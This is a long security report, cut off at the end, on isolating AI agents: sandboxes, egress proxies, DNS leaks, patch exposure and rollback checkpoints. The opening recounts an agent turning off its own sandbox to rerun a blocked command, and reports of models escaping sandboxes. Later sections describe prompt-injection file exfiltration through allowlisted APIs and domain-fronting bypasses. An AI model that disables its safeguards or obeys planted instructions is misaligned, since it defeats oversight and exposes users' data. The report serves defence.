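The Cursor attack shows how an agent can undo its own isolation. Cursor's browser let any web page place text in the agent's input field. A page could hide an instruction there behind a harmless-looking button, and the user only had to press Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the resulting command, but the agent turned off the sandbox and ran the command again, without any instruction on the page to do so. The researchers note that the attack's success depended on the model.

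Other agents have worked around their limits to complete a task. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox for this reason, and *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers a more serious case at OpenAI. A platform that lets the agent request an exception should therefore have someone else decide, or remove the option, as Claude Code's setting does.

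Embedded browsers also have the ordinary flaws of browser software. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) found that many browsers with built-in agents used versions of Chromium, the open-source code behind Google Chrome, that were weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker could combine a prompt injection with a known browser flaw to take over the whole browser.

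Cornelißen advises developers not to open unfamiliar local pages in the built-in browser until the vendors fix the file-reading flaws. An ordinary browser restricts such pages much more tightly. He also recommends logging in to websites only in an ordinary browser, because a thief could have used Copilot's false address to make a fake login page convincing.

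## Restricting network connections

A sandboxed program that can open network connections freely can send out any file it can read. Egress control limits which outside connections the program may open. Anthropic considers a sandbox effective only if it isolates both files and the network.

Suppose the invoice agent runs a malicious script inside a virtual machine with open internet access. Without escaping the virtual machine, the script can read the invoices the agent is working on and upload them to any server. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, adds that such a program could also scan a company's internal network or attack other systems on the internet. He was writing for Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes.

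If the sandbox limits network connections but lets the script write anywhere on the disk, the script could add destinations to the permitted list or put a command in the shell's start-up file. That command would run outside the sandbox, with full network access, the next time the owner opened a terminal. Anthropic therefore warns against giving sandboxed programs write access to start-up files or to folders that hold other programs.

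### One connection through an egress proxy

An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that handles all the sandbox's traffic. If the operator puts only a central bank's website on the allowlist, a script can get an exchange rate for a foreign invoice from that site but can't connect to any other.

In a container setup that Anthropic describes, the container has no network connection, so the script cannot contact the website directly. The container's only link to the outside is a socket, here a local channel to the proxy on the host. The script sends the proxy a hostname, and the proxy checks it against the allowlist. If the hostname matches, the proxy connects to the bank's website and relays the encrypted traffic in both directions. Otherwise, the proxy rejects the request and the script receives an error.

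Claude Code's sandbox normally asks the user whether to allow a new domain, either once or permanently, so approval fatigue can weaken the network limits too. Administrators can turn these prompts off, which makes Claude Code block every unlisted domain.

Programs usually have to be set up to use a proxy. Vercel avoids this by having the host redirect outgoing connections to its firewall. The firewall runs outside the virtual machine, so even a program with full control of that machine cannot switch it off.

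### Leaks through name lookups

Before connecting to a website, a computer looks up the site's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). The lookup can travel to outside servers, and the name in it can contain data. A sandbox that permits these lookups can therefore leak data even if it blocks every other connection.

BeyondTrust reported this problem in an AWS sandbox in September 2025 and later demonstrated interactive remote control of the sandbox. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had rolled it back by 17 November. In December it told BeyondTrust that it would change its description of the sandbox mode instead of fixing the problem. The new description may stop customers from relying on isolation they don't have, but it does not close the leak.

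Vercel applies its domain allowlist to DNS lookups as well as connections, but *Sandbox firewall* describes an exception. If an operator permits IP address ranges and no domains, the sandbox can look up any name, even if the ranges cover only a private network. Such a sandbox could send data to the internet through its lookups, which an operator could easily overlook.

Another mistake Tuttle mentions is software treating an empty allowlist as permission to connect anywhere. Vercel blocks all connections when the policy is empty, which is the fail-safe default. But if the operator sets no policy at all, a new Vercel sandbox has unrestricted internet access.

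### Hostname filtering and traffic inspection

Most web traffic is encrypted, but a program normally sends the hostname in readable form at the start of the connection, so a proxy can filter by hostname without decrypting anything. To apply rules to the request itself, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, as some credential brokers do.

| | Filtering by hostname | Decrypting and inspecting |
|---|---|---|
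| What the proxy sees | Hostname, timing and amount of traffic | Entire requests and responses |
| What rules can cover | Which hostnames a program may connect to | Also web addresses, methods and accounts |
| Main weakness | The encrypted request may be for a different site | Stolen data can look like legitimate content |
| Cost in privacy | The proxy's operator learns which sites the agent contacts | The operator can also read passwords, messages and documents |
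| Likely breakage | Connections without a readable hostname | Also programs that reject the proxy's certificate |

Hostname filtering can be bypassed because large hosting companies serve many websites from the same infrastructure. A program can give an approved hostname at the start of the connection and a different one in the encrypted request, a technique called domain fronting. According to Vercel, many hosting providers reject such mismatched requests, but its own firewall does not prevent them by default.

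Claude Code's built-in proxy filters by hostname and, according to Anthropic's deployment guide, does not decrypt traffic by default. Anthropic acknowledges that a program in the sandbox could therefore reach hosts outside the allowlist. It advises users who need stronger protection to supply their own decrypting proxy and install its certificate in the sandbox. Anthropic calls stronger filtering of encrypted traffic "an active area of development".

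Pluto Security found in April 2026 that Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents, sent outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypted and inspected it. Inspection is probably easier there because Anthropic controls the environment and can install the proxy's certificate before the agent starts. Pluto also found that any program in the sandbox could read the full list of permitted hosts, which would help an attacker choose a destination for stolen data.

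Vercel's firewall filters most domains by hostname and decrypts traffic only for domains whose rules require it. This is a sensible compromise, since an operator can inspect traffic to a storage service without reading the agent's traffic to every other site. Each sandbox has its own certificate authority, which Vercel discards when the sandbox stops.

### Data loss through allowed destinations

Many of the sites an agent needs, such as code hosts, storage services and public package registries, accept uploads from anyone with an account. A storage service may also keep different customers' files under one domain. If one of these sites is on the allowlist, a malicious program can upload stolen files to an attacker's account there, and the proxy permits the connection because the hostname is allowed.

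Cowork leaked files this way. Its allowlist included Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent access to every function the domain offers.

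Operators cannot always remove such destinations. For instance, GitHub restricts its Copilot agent with a firewall by default, but the firewall always allows the hosts Copilot uses to work with GitHub.

The security company Lasso found a similar weakness in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's container for OpenClaw. In *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*, Underhill (2026) reports that Lasso's researchers stole data through trusted tools and approved connections. The attacks worked with the sandbox's default configuration. Lasso explains that the network policies control where data can go but "cannot evaluate the intent of the agent's actions".

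### Limits on accounts and requests

Anthropic fixed Cowork by checking each request's account as well as its destination. A proxy in the virtual machine now decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and forwards only requests that carry the machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic put the proxy inside the machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The proxy may be easier to tamper with there if a program gains full control of the machine.

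A credential broker can have a similar effect. Vercel's firewall can replace the key in a request with the operator's own, so an ordinary upload goes to the operator's account. This doesn't help if the operator's account can post publicly, for example by commenting on a public repository.

Operators can also restrict web requests by method, which indicates a request's purpose. GET normally asks for a page, and POST sends data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that limits the cloud version of Codex to GET and two other methods meant for reading. In one of OpenAI's examples, a planted instruction in a bug report leads Codex to upload details of the latest code change to an outside server. The setting would block that upload because the upload uses POST.

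A GET request can still carry a little data in the web address. This matters most if the attacker can see the requests that reach the site, so the setting works best with a short allowlist of sites run by trusted organisations. The setting also blocks some harmless requests, because POST isn't used only for writing. Git uses it to download repositories over the web, and most AI services use it to receive questions.

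Rules for particular web addresses are more precise. On Vercel, an operator can attach a key only to POST requests for one part of a service and refuse all other requests to that service. The refusal needs a separate rule at the end of the list. If the operator leaves it out, requests that match no earlier rule still reach the service, but without the key.

### Read-only mirrors and separate stages

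An agent that only needs to install software can use a read-only mirror, a local copy of approved packages. The agent can download from the mirror but has nowhere to upload a file. A caching proxy is less safe because it fetches packages from the internet on request, so it has the outside connection that the sandbox lacks. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model OpenAI was testing reached the internet through a flaw in such a proxy, the only service on its allowlist.

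Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents had no need for the proxy. He suggested that they instead ask a person or another agent to put packages in a read-only location. This removes the agents' route to the internet, but somebody has to handle each request, and an agent working overnight may wait until morning for a missing package.

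Operators can also allow network access during setup and block it afterwards. By default, the cloud version of Codex lets setup scripts use the internet to install software but blocks access once the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of its internet access guide. Vercel lets an operator change the network policy while a sandbox is running, so a workflow can download what it needs and then cut all connections before it runs untrusted code.

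In one of Vercel's examples, the sandbox installs packages, downloads a dataset and only then loses its internet access. A malicious package could leave a program running that sends the dataset out before access is cut off. It would be safer to install the packages, restrict the sandbox to the storage service, download the data, and then block all connections. The workflow should also confirm that each network policy change has taken effect, because a failed update leaves the old policy in force.

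Working in stages doesn't suit every agent. The invoice agent reads messages from strangers, handles private documents and uses the mail service throughout its work, so it can't safely disconnect at any point.

### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

In October 2026 the security start-up AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filtering. Its researchers found that an agent confined by an allowlist could get data to a server that was not on the list. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the flaw involves how servers validate digital certificates. The sandbox connected only to an approved server, so the filter had no forbidden connection to block.

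AIR's chief technology officer, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel had told AIR that it needed time because it was not yet clear how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no evidence of attacks but could not rule them out. The flaw appeared to have existed for a long time.

This leak is plausibly hard to fix, because Vercel does not control the approved server that passes the data on. Until there is a patch, operators can reduce the risk by shortening the allowlist. Vercel's strictest setting, which blocks all outgoing traffic, should prevent the leak because it leaves no approved server to contact. It is practical for stages when the agent works only with files it already has.

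### Legitimate tasks that break

Strict network limits also block useful work. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user's software tests could not reach a financial service they needed. The tests ran on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. Another user explained that they used a standard Node.js function that tries to connect directly unless it is configured to use the proxy, so the connection failed. Anthropic's guidance describes the same behaviour and a setting in newer versions of Node.js that corrects it.

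Such failures can be hard to diagnose because a blocked connection looks much like a broken service. In another thread, *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a user complained in October 2025 that Codex could reach common package registries but no other domains, despite a setting meant to give full access. Lasso's researchers had to add OpenAI's API to NemoClaw's allowlist by hand before they could use OpenClaw with their OpenAI key.

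Vercel's firewall cannot filter unencrypted web traffic by domain, so the operator has to allow it by IP address. The firewall can filter connections to Postgres, a common database system, only if they use a type of encryption it supports. When the firewall decrypts traffic, a program with its own list of trusted certificates may refuse to connect until someone adds the sandbox's certificate to that list.

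These are individual reports and documented limits. There seem to be no published measurements of how often legitimate tasks fail under a strict allowlist, so operators have to find out for their own work. Anthropic advises starting with minimal permissions and reviewing the log of blocked attempts to learn what the agent needs. Before adding a domain from that log, an operator should check whether strangers can receive data uploaded to it.

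## Finding and patching flaws quickly

Researchers have found flaws in credential brokers, plugin permissions, command checks and sandboxes. A patch protects an installation only once its owner has applied it. The time until then, when attackers can still use a known flaw against the installation, is called its exposure window.

### From report to installation

Fixing a flaw in an open-source platform usually takes five steps. A researcher reports the flaw privately, and the maintainers fix the code in the public repository. They then include the fix in a release, a numbered version of the software, and publish a security advisory that names that version. Finally, each owner installs the new version.

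A fix in a public repository can show a careful reader where a flaw is before the flaw is disclosed. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a study of how to derive test attacks from code changes, found that developers had patched 97.1 per cent of the flaws in its dataset before disclosing them. The median gap between patch and disclosure was 18 days, and the mean was 147. During that gap, an attacker who reads the repository can learn of the flaw before an owner who waits for the advisory.

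### CVE-2026-25253 in OpenClaw

Owners control OpenClaw's gateway from a web page. In January 2026 this page accepted a gateway address from a link, connected to it without asking, and sent it the owner's gateway token. An attacker who got an owner to open a crafted link could use the token to switch off approvals and sandboxing and run commands on the owner's machine. According to the advisory text in GitLab's database, a gateway that listened only on the loopback address was also vulnerable because the owner's own browser made the connection.

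*One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes how an autonomous hacking agent built by the security company Ethiack found the flaw. *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the release date and the severity, 8.8 out of 10. *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (US National Vulnerability Database, 2026) gives the date of the CVE record.

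| Date in 2026 | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Report | Ethiack's agent confirmed the flaw after 1 hour 44 minutes, and Ethiack reported it three hours later |
| 27 January | Fix | Ethiack submitted a proposed repair, as the maintainers had asked |
| 28 January | Fix | The repair entered OpenClaw's main code |
| 30 January | Release | OpenClaw released version 2026.1.29 |
| 1–2 February | Advisory | The CVE record and the project's advisory appeared |
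| From 30 January | Installation | Owners updated at their own pace |

The maintainers added a fix to the main code 51.5 hours after the report and released it about four days after the report. Google took about seven months to finish repairing Dialogflow CX. But Ethiack's account, which links to working attack code, is dated 29 January, a day before the maintainers' release. Ethiack later edited the page, so it may have added the link then.

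The fix makes the page ask for confirmation before it connects to a new gateway. The security company depthfirst had found the flaw independently, and its *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) advises owners to upgrade and replace any token that may have leaked. On 3 February the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) that code demonstrating an attack existed, a lower category than known attacks.

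### How many installations stayed unpatched

On the day of CISA's entry, four days after the release, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) reported more than 17,500 internet-facing installations that were still vulnerable. By 9 February the security company SecurityScorecard had found control panels at 28,663 internet addresses and judged 12,812 of them open to remote takeover. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that many ran outdated versions although patches existed.

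The drop from 17,500 to 12,812 doesn't show progress in patching, because two companies counted in different ways. SecurityScorecard's figures are also hard to reconcile. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 instances, 63 per cent of them vulnerable, but 12,812 is 32 per cent of the instances and 45 per cent of the addresses. The 63 per cent must therefore include other weaknesses or be a share of a different total.

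Installations were also growing fast, from 1,000 to more than 21,000 in the last week of January alone, according to CyberInsider's *Critical 1-click RCE bug in OpenClaw enables full system takeover*. The number of exposed machines in SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* rose as more people adopted the software, whereas repeated scans for a flaw normally find fewer each time. New users presumably installed the repaired version, so this growth does not mean that more gateways had this flaw.

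Later counts of exposed installations don't show how fast owners update. *ASTELD* (2026), a study from August, cites reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing installations, of which over 15,000 were open to takeover through known flaws. An article on longform.social compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 in February with the 63,070 that the scanning company Censys confirmed on 31 March, and attributes the difference to methods and dates. None of these scans can detect gateways that listen only on their own machine, which CVE-2026-25253 also affected. Measuring how fast owners update would require tracking the versions in use over time, and no such figures for OpenClaw seem to be public.

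### A model of exposure

A simple model can still show which delays matter most. Suppose there are N installations and half of those still unpatched update every h days. Then N × 2^(−t/h) remain unpatched t days after the release. Adding these up over all later days gives the exposure in installation-days, where one installation-day is one installation left unpatched for one day:

exposure after release = N × h / ln 2

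The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693. With the invented values N = 100,000 and h = 7, exposure after release is about 1.01 million installation-days.

Nobody can update before the release, so each day of waiting adds N installation-days. Releasing the fix two days sooner saves 200,000 installation-days. Halving h to 3.5 days saves about 505,000, about as much as releasing five days sooner. OpenClaw released its fix for CVE-2026-25253 about four days after the report, so with these numbers even an instant release would have saved less than halving the update time.

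The formula assumes that everyone updates eventually. Suppose a tenth of owners never do, perhaps because they have forgotten that the agent is running. In the first 90 days, the 90,000 installations that do update contribute about 909,000 installation-days of exposure, and the 10,000 that never update contribute 900,000. After that, almost all the exposure comes from those 10,000, and faster releases don't reduce it.

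### How soon attackers use a published fix

An unpatched installation is in more danger once somebody has a working attack. If building one takes *a* days from the release, the remaining exposure is the earlier figure multiplied by 2^(−*a*/*h*). With *h* = 7 and *a* = 30, about 52,000 installation-days remain. If the attack is ready on the day of release, all 1.01 million remain, almost 20 times as many.

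It used to be reasonable to assume that attackers would need a month to exploit a flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. They then tested how much faster Anthropic's models could develop an exploit from a patch. For each of 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, they gave each model the code change, the component's name, the severity rating, and the engine from before and after the patch. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight. The first took just under an hour, and Firefox users would have waited another 18 days for the release containing that patch.

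The model also built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows patches, without source code and at an average cost of about $2,000. The Firefox tests targeted only the browser's engine, and an attacker would still have to find victims and avoid detection. Anthropic had turned off its safeguards for the publicly available models it tested, but safeguards give little protection when anyone can download a capable model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test of GLM 5.3, a downloadable model. It turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users could get the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

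OpenClaw's fixes are easy to study because its source code is public. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 OpenClaw advisories published by mid-May and traced 472 of them to the code change that fixed the flaw.

Observed attacks have risen less than these tests might suggest. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to the first evidence of attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws grew sharply. Of the 495 flaws, 28 were in AI products. Attackers who broke into Langflow, a tool for building agents, collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude.

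*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a much more alarming trend, with the median time from disclosure to first exploit falling from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Part of the difference arises because its data include public collections of attack code as well as records of attacks. It also groups flaws by year of disclosure, which makes exploitation in recent years look faster than it is, because a flaw disclosed in 2025 that attackers first use in 2027 is not in the data yet.

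Most flaws have no known attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that between 1.4 and 2.4 per cent had been exploited by late October, depending on the group of software makers. But owners cannot tell in advance which flaws will be exploited, and many can now be attacked cheaply within hours. CISA's current guidance asks for the most dangerous flaws to be patched in as little as three days. With a half-life of seven days, 74 per cent of installations would still be unpatched by then. Updating 90 per cent in three days would require a half-life of less than one day.

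### The 470 OpenClaw advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied every advisory filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced most or all of the first 73, which were filed by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first group, and 247 more came by mid-April. The rate rose from about four a day to more than 12, then fell to about five.

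| Part of OpenClaw | February snapshot | Mid-April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command checks | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Passing tool calls to tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider, links between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
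| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway had the most advisories and the most serious ones, with seven rated critical and 47 high. One mistake recurred in the messaging channels. Thirteen of the 35 February advisories concerned allowlists that identified senders by names they could change. On Nextcloud Talk, any user could adopt an approved person's display name and give the agent orders. On Telegram, someone could claim a username that an approved contact had given up. Both services assign each account a permanent identifier, which OpenClaw could have checked instead.

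Severity ratings assess each flaw separately, but Suwansathit and colleagues show that three lesser flaws together allowed full control of the host. The code that sends messages and the code that handles the agent's tool calls both accepted any gateway address the caller supplied, so a manipulated agent could be made to send the gateway token to an attacker's server. The gateway then let anyone with that token change the list of approved commands. The study describes the three flaws as three advisories of moderate or high severity, but its references list the repairs for the two address flaws under a single advisory.

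In two of the three flaws, the software accepted a gateway address from an untrusted source and sent the token there, which is the same error that caused CVE-2026-25253. An operator who postponed one of the repairs because of its moderate rating could have left the whole attack route open.

### Problems that users report

Advisories cover only what the maintainers accept as flaws. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines what users and developers complained about. The researchers selected 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and labelled them using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A report could have several labels, and the 342 reports had 521 in total.

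Access control was the largest group, with 184 labels (35.3 per cent). It covers open gateways, weak logins and agents that exceeded their permissions, such as one that sent Discord and Instagram messages its owner had not authorised. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18.4 per cent and injection 16.7 per cent. Badly protected secrets accounted for 6.7 per cent, but this figure understates credential problems because many data exposure reports also involve leaked keys.

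The labels describe what people reported, and the researchers did not test whether each weakness was exploitable. When they collected the GitHub issues, 137 of the 180 (76 per cent) were closed. Not all of these were necessarily fixed, since maintainers also close issues they reject or consider duplicates.

Akhond and colleagues also extracted 543 pieces of advice from the Reddit comments and sorted them into seven strategies. The most common were limiting the agent's access (27 per cent) and isolation (17 per cent). Installing updates promptly is not among the seven, so the commenters apparently trusted limiting the damage more than keeping up with patches.

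### Fixes that miss an equivalent path

Even an owner who updates promptly may not be safe, because a patch can be incomplete. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, could load and run code from a local tools file without the operator's permission. The patch for this flaw, CVE-2026-40287, added a permission check in two places, but the maintainers missed a third, which loaded tools through templates and also ran the file without permission. The remaining flaw was later recorded as CVE-2026-44334 and described as a bypass of the first patch.

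In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) tested both routes with harmless code that only left a marker when it ran. The operator's permission was switched off, so none of the code should have run.

| PraisonAI version | Route in the original report | Route through templates |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Code ran | Code ran |
| 4.6.31 | Blocked | Code ran |
| 4.6.32 | Blocked | Blocked |

Someone who checked version 4.6.31 by repeating the original attack would have concluded that the flaw was gone. Garware also ran each test with permission switched on, and accepted a "blocked" result only if the code ran when permitted. Without this control, a program too broken to load any tools would have looked repaired.

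The advisories also had errors. The records for the first PraisonAI flaw list 4.5.139 as the repaired version, but the check first appears in 4.5.140. For a flaw in CrewAI, another agent framework, the official record gives no repaired version. Other databases listed every version after 1.10.2rc1 as safe by inference, but Garware found that 1.11.0 still let an agent write files outside its folder, while 1.11.1 did not. An owner who relied on the PraisonAI records or those databases could have installed a vulnerable version believing it was safe.

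In four other cases, three in the framework Langroid and one in Agno, the older version failed the test and the next one passed. Garware chose all the cases by hand, and only PraisonAI had a second route that stayed open after a repair, so the study does not show how common incomplete fixes are. The PraisonAI test also called the loading functions directly instead of reproducing a full attack over the network.

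AI now writes some of these repairs. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) found signs that coding agents, most often Claude, worked on the fixes in 469 advisories. In 448 of them, the code change itself included a credit to an agent, and 249 of the 469 concerned high or critical flaws. GitHub took an average of 22 days to review these advisories, compared with 19 for others published in the same months, but the difference could be due to chance. Review time does not measure whether a repair works. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, cites an August study whose title describes frontier models' patches as "often" flawed. A reviewer should repeat the reported attack and look for other routes to the same operation, whether a person or an AI wrote the repair.

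### Patching and redesign

Defenders of OpenClaw's approach can point out that many of its repairs were simple. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the maintainers fixed the Nextcloud Talk and Telegram flaws by deleting the comparison with changeable names. The maintainers also fixed the Twilio phone channel by deleting an exception that skipped a signature check, and blocked the last step of the three-flaw route by removing two entries from a list of permitted commands. Deletions like these are quick to write and easy to review. The repairs to command parsing and the Docker settings were larger and needed new modules.

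A high advisory count also partly reflects how many people are looking for flaws. By September 2026, OpenClaw had 629 advisories in GitHub's reviewed database, more than any other project, according to Segal and colleagues. But the whole database had gained 10,492 advisories in under nine months, about three times as many as in any full year from 2023 to 2025. A less popular agent with few advisories may have just as many flaws that nobody has reported.

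The case for redesign is that the same errors keep returning. Fifteen messaging channels each had their own code for recognising a sender, so different developers could make the same mistake independently. Some of the project's tests required the faulty behaviour. One checked that Telegram usernames worked in the allowlist, so the maintainers had to reverse it when they fixed the flaw. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 of these flaws. They also want a single point that checks each request from start to finish, because each component in the three-flaw route relied on an assumption that seemed reasonable by itself.

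A mistake in a shared check affects every channel, but a single repair fixes them all, and reviewers have one piece of code to examine instead of 15. In the exposure model, preventing a flaw avoids all 1.01 million installation-days of exposure, twice as many as halving the update time.

An audit by the security company Trail of Bits, completed in September, gives some support to both sides. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, of which none were critical, two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. OpenClaw had released fixes for all that needed them. This is a better result than in the spring, although an audit is not directly comparable to a collection of advisories. Yet the auditors again found permissions that were lost between the steps of a request, and checks that covered a different resource from the one the agent then used. Errors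 between components were still appearing after more than 600 advisories, which is strong evidence that fixing them one by one is not enough. But redesign takes time, so owners need the individual patches in the meantime.

### Automatic updates

Automatic updates shorten the half-life without relying on owners to read advisories. Firefox downloads patches in the background and needs only a restart to apply them. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update service for companies, typically offers a patch to 90 per cent of devices within seven days, according to Xiao and colleagues, and forces a restart on day 11. In the model, cutting the half-life from seven days to one reduces exposure after release from 1.01 million to about 144,000 installation-days.

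A malicious release spreads equally fast. In February 2026, attackers published a malicious version of a coding agent's command-line tool, Cline CLI 2.3.0, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. *CVE-2026-25253 Explained*, on the unofficial site OpenClaw Hub, lists this among that month's attacks. Computers that automatically installed the newest version while it was available would have received the attackers' code from the usual source.

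If someone detects and withdraws such a release after 12 hours, about 4,800 of 100,000 installations would already have it with a half-life of seven days, and about 29,300 with a half-life of one day. These numbers are not directly comparable with installation-days, because an unpatched agent may never be attacked, but every agent that installs a malicious release runs the attacker's code.

A short waiting period reduces this risk but prolongs exposure to ordinary flaws. If every installation waited one day before updating automatically, exposure to an ordinary flaw would rise from 144,000 to 244,000 installation-days, still less than a quarter of the original figure. A release withdrawn within 12 hours would reach none of these installations. The wait works only if somebody examines new releases during that day, and if attackers already have a working exploit, it leaves owners unprotected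 for a day. Maintainers could let urgent repairs skip the wait, but an attacker who can publish a release could also mark it as urgent. The exception would therefore need approval from a second person, with a signing key that the ordinary release process cannot use.

Updates can also break a working agent, which gives owners a reason to turn updates off. The Telegram repair would have locked out every approved contact listed by username, so OpenClaw's maintainers supplied a command that replaces each username with the contact's permanent number. OpenClaw also offers a long-term support version, which received the repairs from the September audit alongside the regular version. For an agent with access to mail and files, installing updates automatically after a short delay seems safer than waiting for the owner to act, provided the owner can restore the previous version if the new one fails.

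## Rolling an agent back to an earlier state

Many platforms let an owner roll an agent back after it makes a mistake, much as the owner can undo a bad update by reinstalling the previous version. The platform saves the agent's state at intervals as checkpoints, and a rollback restores one of them. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 79 per cent of respondents had reversed an agent's action, although Kore.ai, which commissioned the survey, sells agent software.

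A rollback restores only the state inside its recovery boundary. That boundary usually excludes external effects, which are changes the agent has made outside its own environment, such as a payment or a sent message.

### Three recovery boundaries

In the LangGraph framework, developers build an agent as a graph of steps, or nodes, each of which might call the model or a tool. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves a checkpoint after every super-step, which is one round of running all the scheduled nodes. The checkpoint contains the framework's own records, such as messages, intermediate results and the list of nodes to run next. If a graph reads an invoice and then pays it, a developer can resume from the checkpoint between the two nodes. LangGraph then skips the reading and runs the payment node again, including its model calls and its requests to outside services. Resuming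 does not restore files that the agent changed.

Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, copies the project's files into a hidden Git repository, separate from the developer's own, after each edit or command. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes how the developer can then restore the files, delete the later part of the conversation, or do both. Cline does not save or restore running programs, installed software or files outside the project.

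E2B rents out cloud sandboxes and can save an entire sandbox, including its files, memory and running programs. E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* explains that the developer's code decides when to take a snapshot. Taking one briefly pauses the sandbox and drops its open connections. To roll back, the developer starts a new sandbox from the snapshot. Even a snapshot of the whole sandbox may not include the agent's conversation, because the program that calls the model can run outside the sandbox. For instance, a snapshot of Cowork's virtual machine would miss the agent's main loop, which runs on the host.

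| | LangGraph | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saves | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | Project files, linked to a point in the conversation | All files, memory and running programs in the sandbox |
| When it saves | After each super-step | After each edit or command | When the developer's code requests it |
| What it leaves out | Files, running programs, outside services | Running programs, installed software, other folders, outside services | Everything outside the sandbox |

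What a rollback restores also depends on settings and on how the agent made a change. LangGraph can write its checkpoints to storage before the next step, during it, or only when the whole graph stops. The last setting is the fastest, but a crash partway through loses all the intermediate state. Claude Code restores files that Claude changed with its editing tools, but Anthropic warns that it does not restore files changed by shell commands or most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts. A rollback in Google's Agent Development Kit covers one session. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* states that changes to data shared between sessions and to external systems are not undone. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, can save project files much as Cline does, but Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* notes that this has been off by default since version 2, partly because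 most users never roll back.

Cline's documentation suggests letting the agent work without approvals and rolling back if something goes wrong, and says that "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". This is reasonable advice for code edits, but Cline can also run commands and call MCP servers. Restoring the project folder does not unsend an email or bring back a deleted cloud database.

### What the agent runs on after a rollback

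Wu and colleagues model an agent as a set of components, such as its conversation, its files and its running tools. A checkpoint covers some set *K* of them. After a rollback, the agent runs on

recovered state = (s_i for each component i in K, ρ_j for each component j outside K, W_now)

Here s_i is the state of component *i* when the platform saved the checkpoint, and ρ_j is the state after the rollback of a component *j* that the checkpoint doesn't cover. That state may be newer than the checkpoint if the component kept running, or older if it restarted from scratch. W_now is the state of the outside world at the time of the rollback.

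Suppose the invoice agent reaches a checkpoint at 09:00, pays a bill at 09:05 and saves the receipt at 09:10. At 10:00 the owner restores only the conversation. The conversation now contains no record of the payment, but the receipt is still in the folder and the money has left the bank account. No uninterrupted run could have produced this state, even though the platform restored the checkpoint perfectly.

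Wu and colleagues call the property that this rollback breaks "execution continuity". It requires that whatever the agent relies on after a rollback, such as an approval or a test result, fit a history that could have happened without one. An attacker can break continuity without touching the checkpoints. It may be enough to control a skill or service the agent uses, cause an error at the right moment, and wait for somebody to roll back.

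### Five ways a correct rollback can fail

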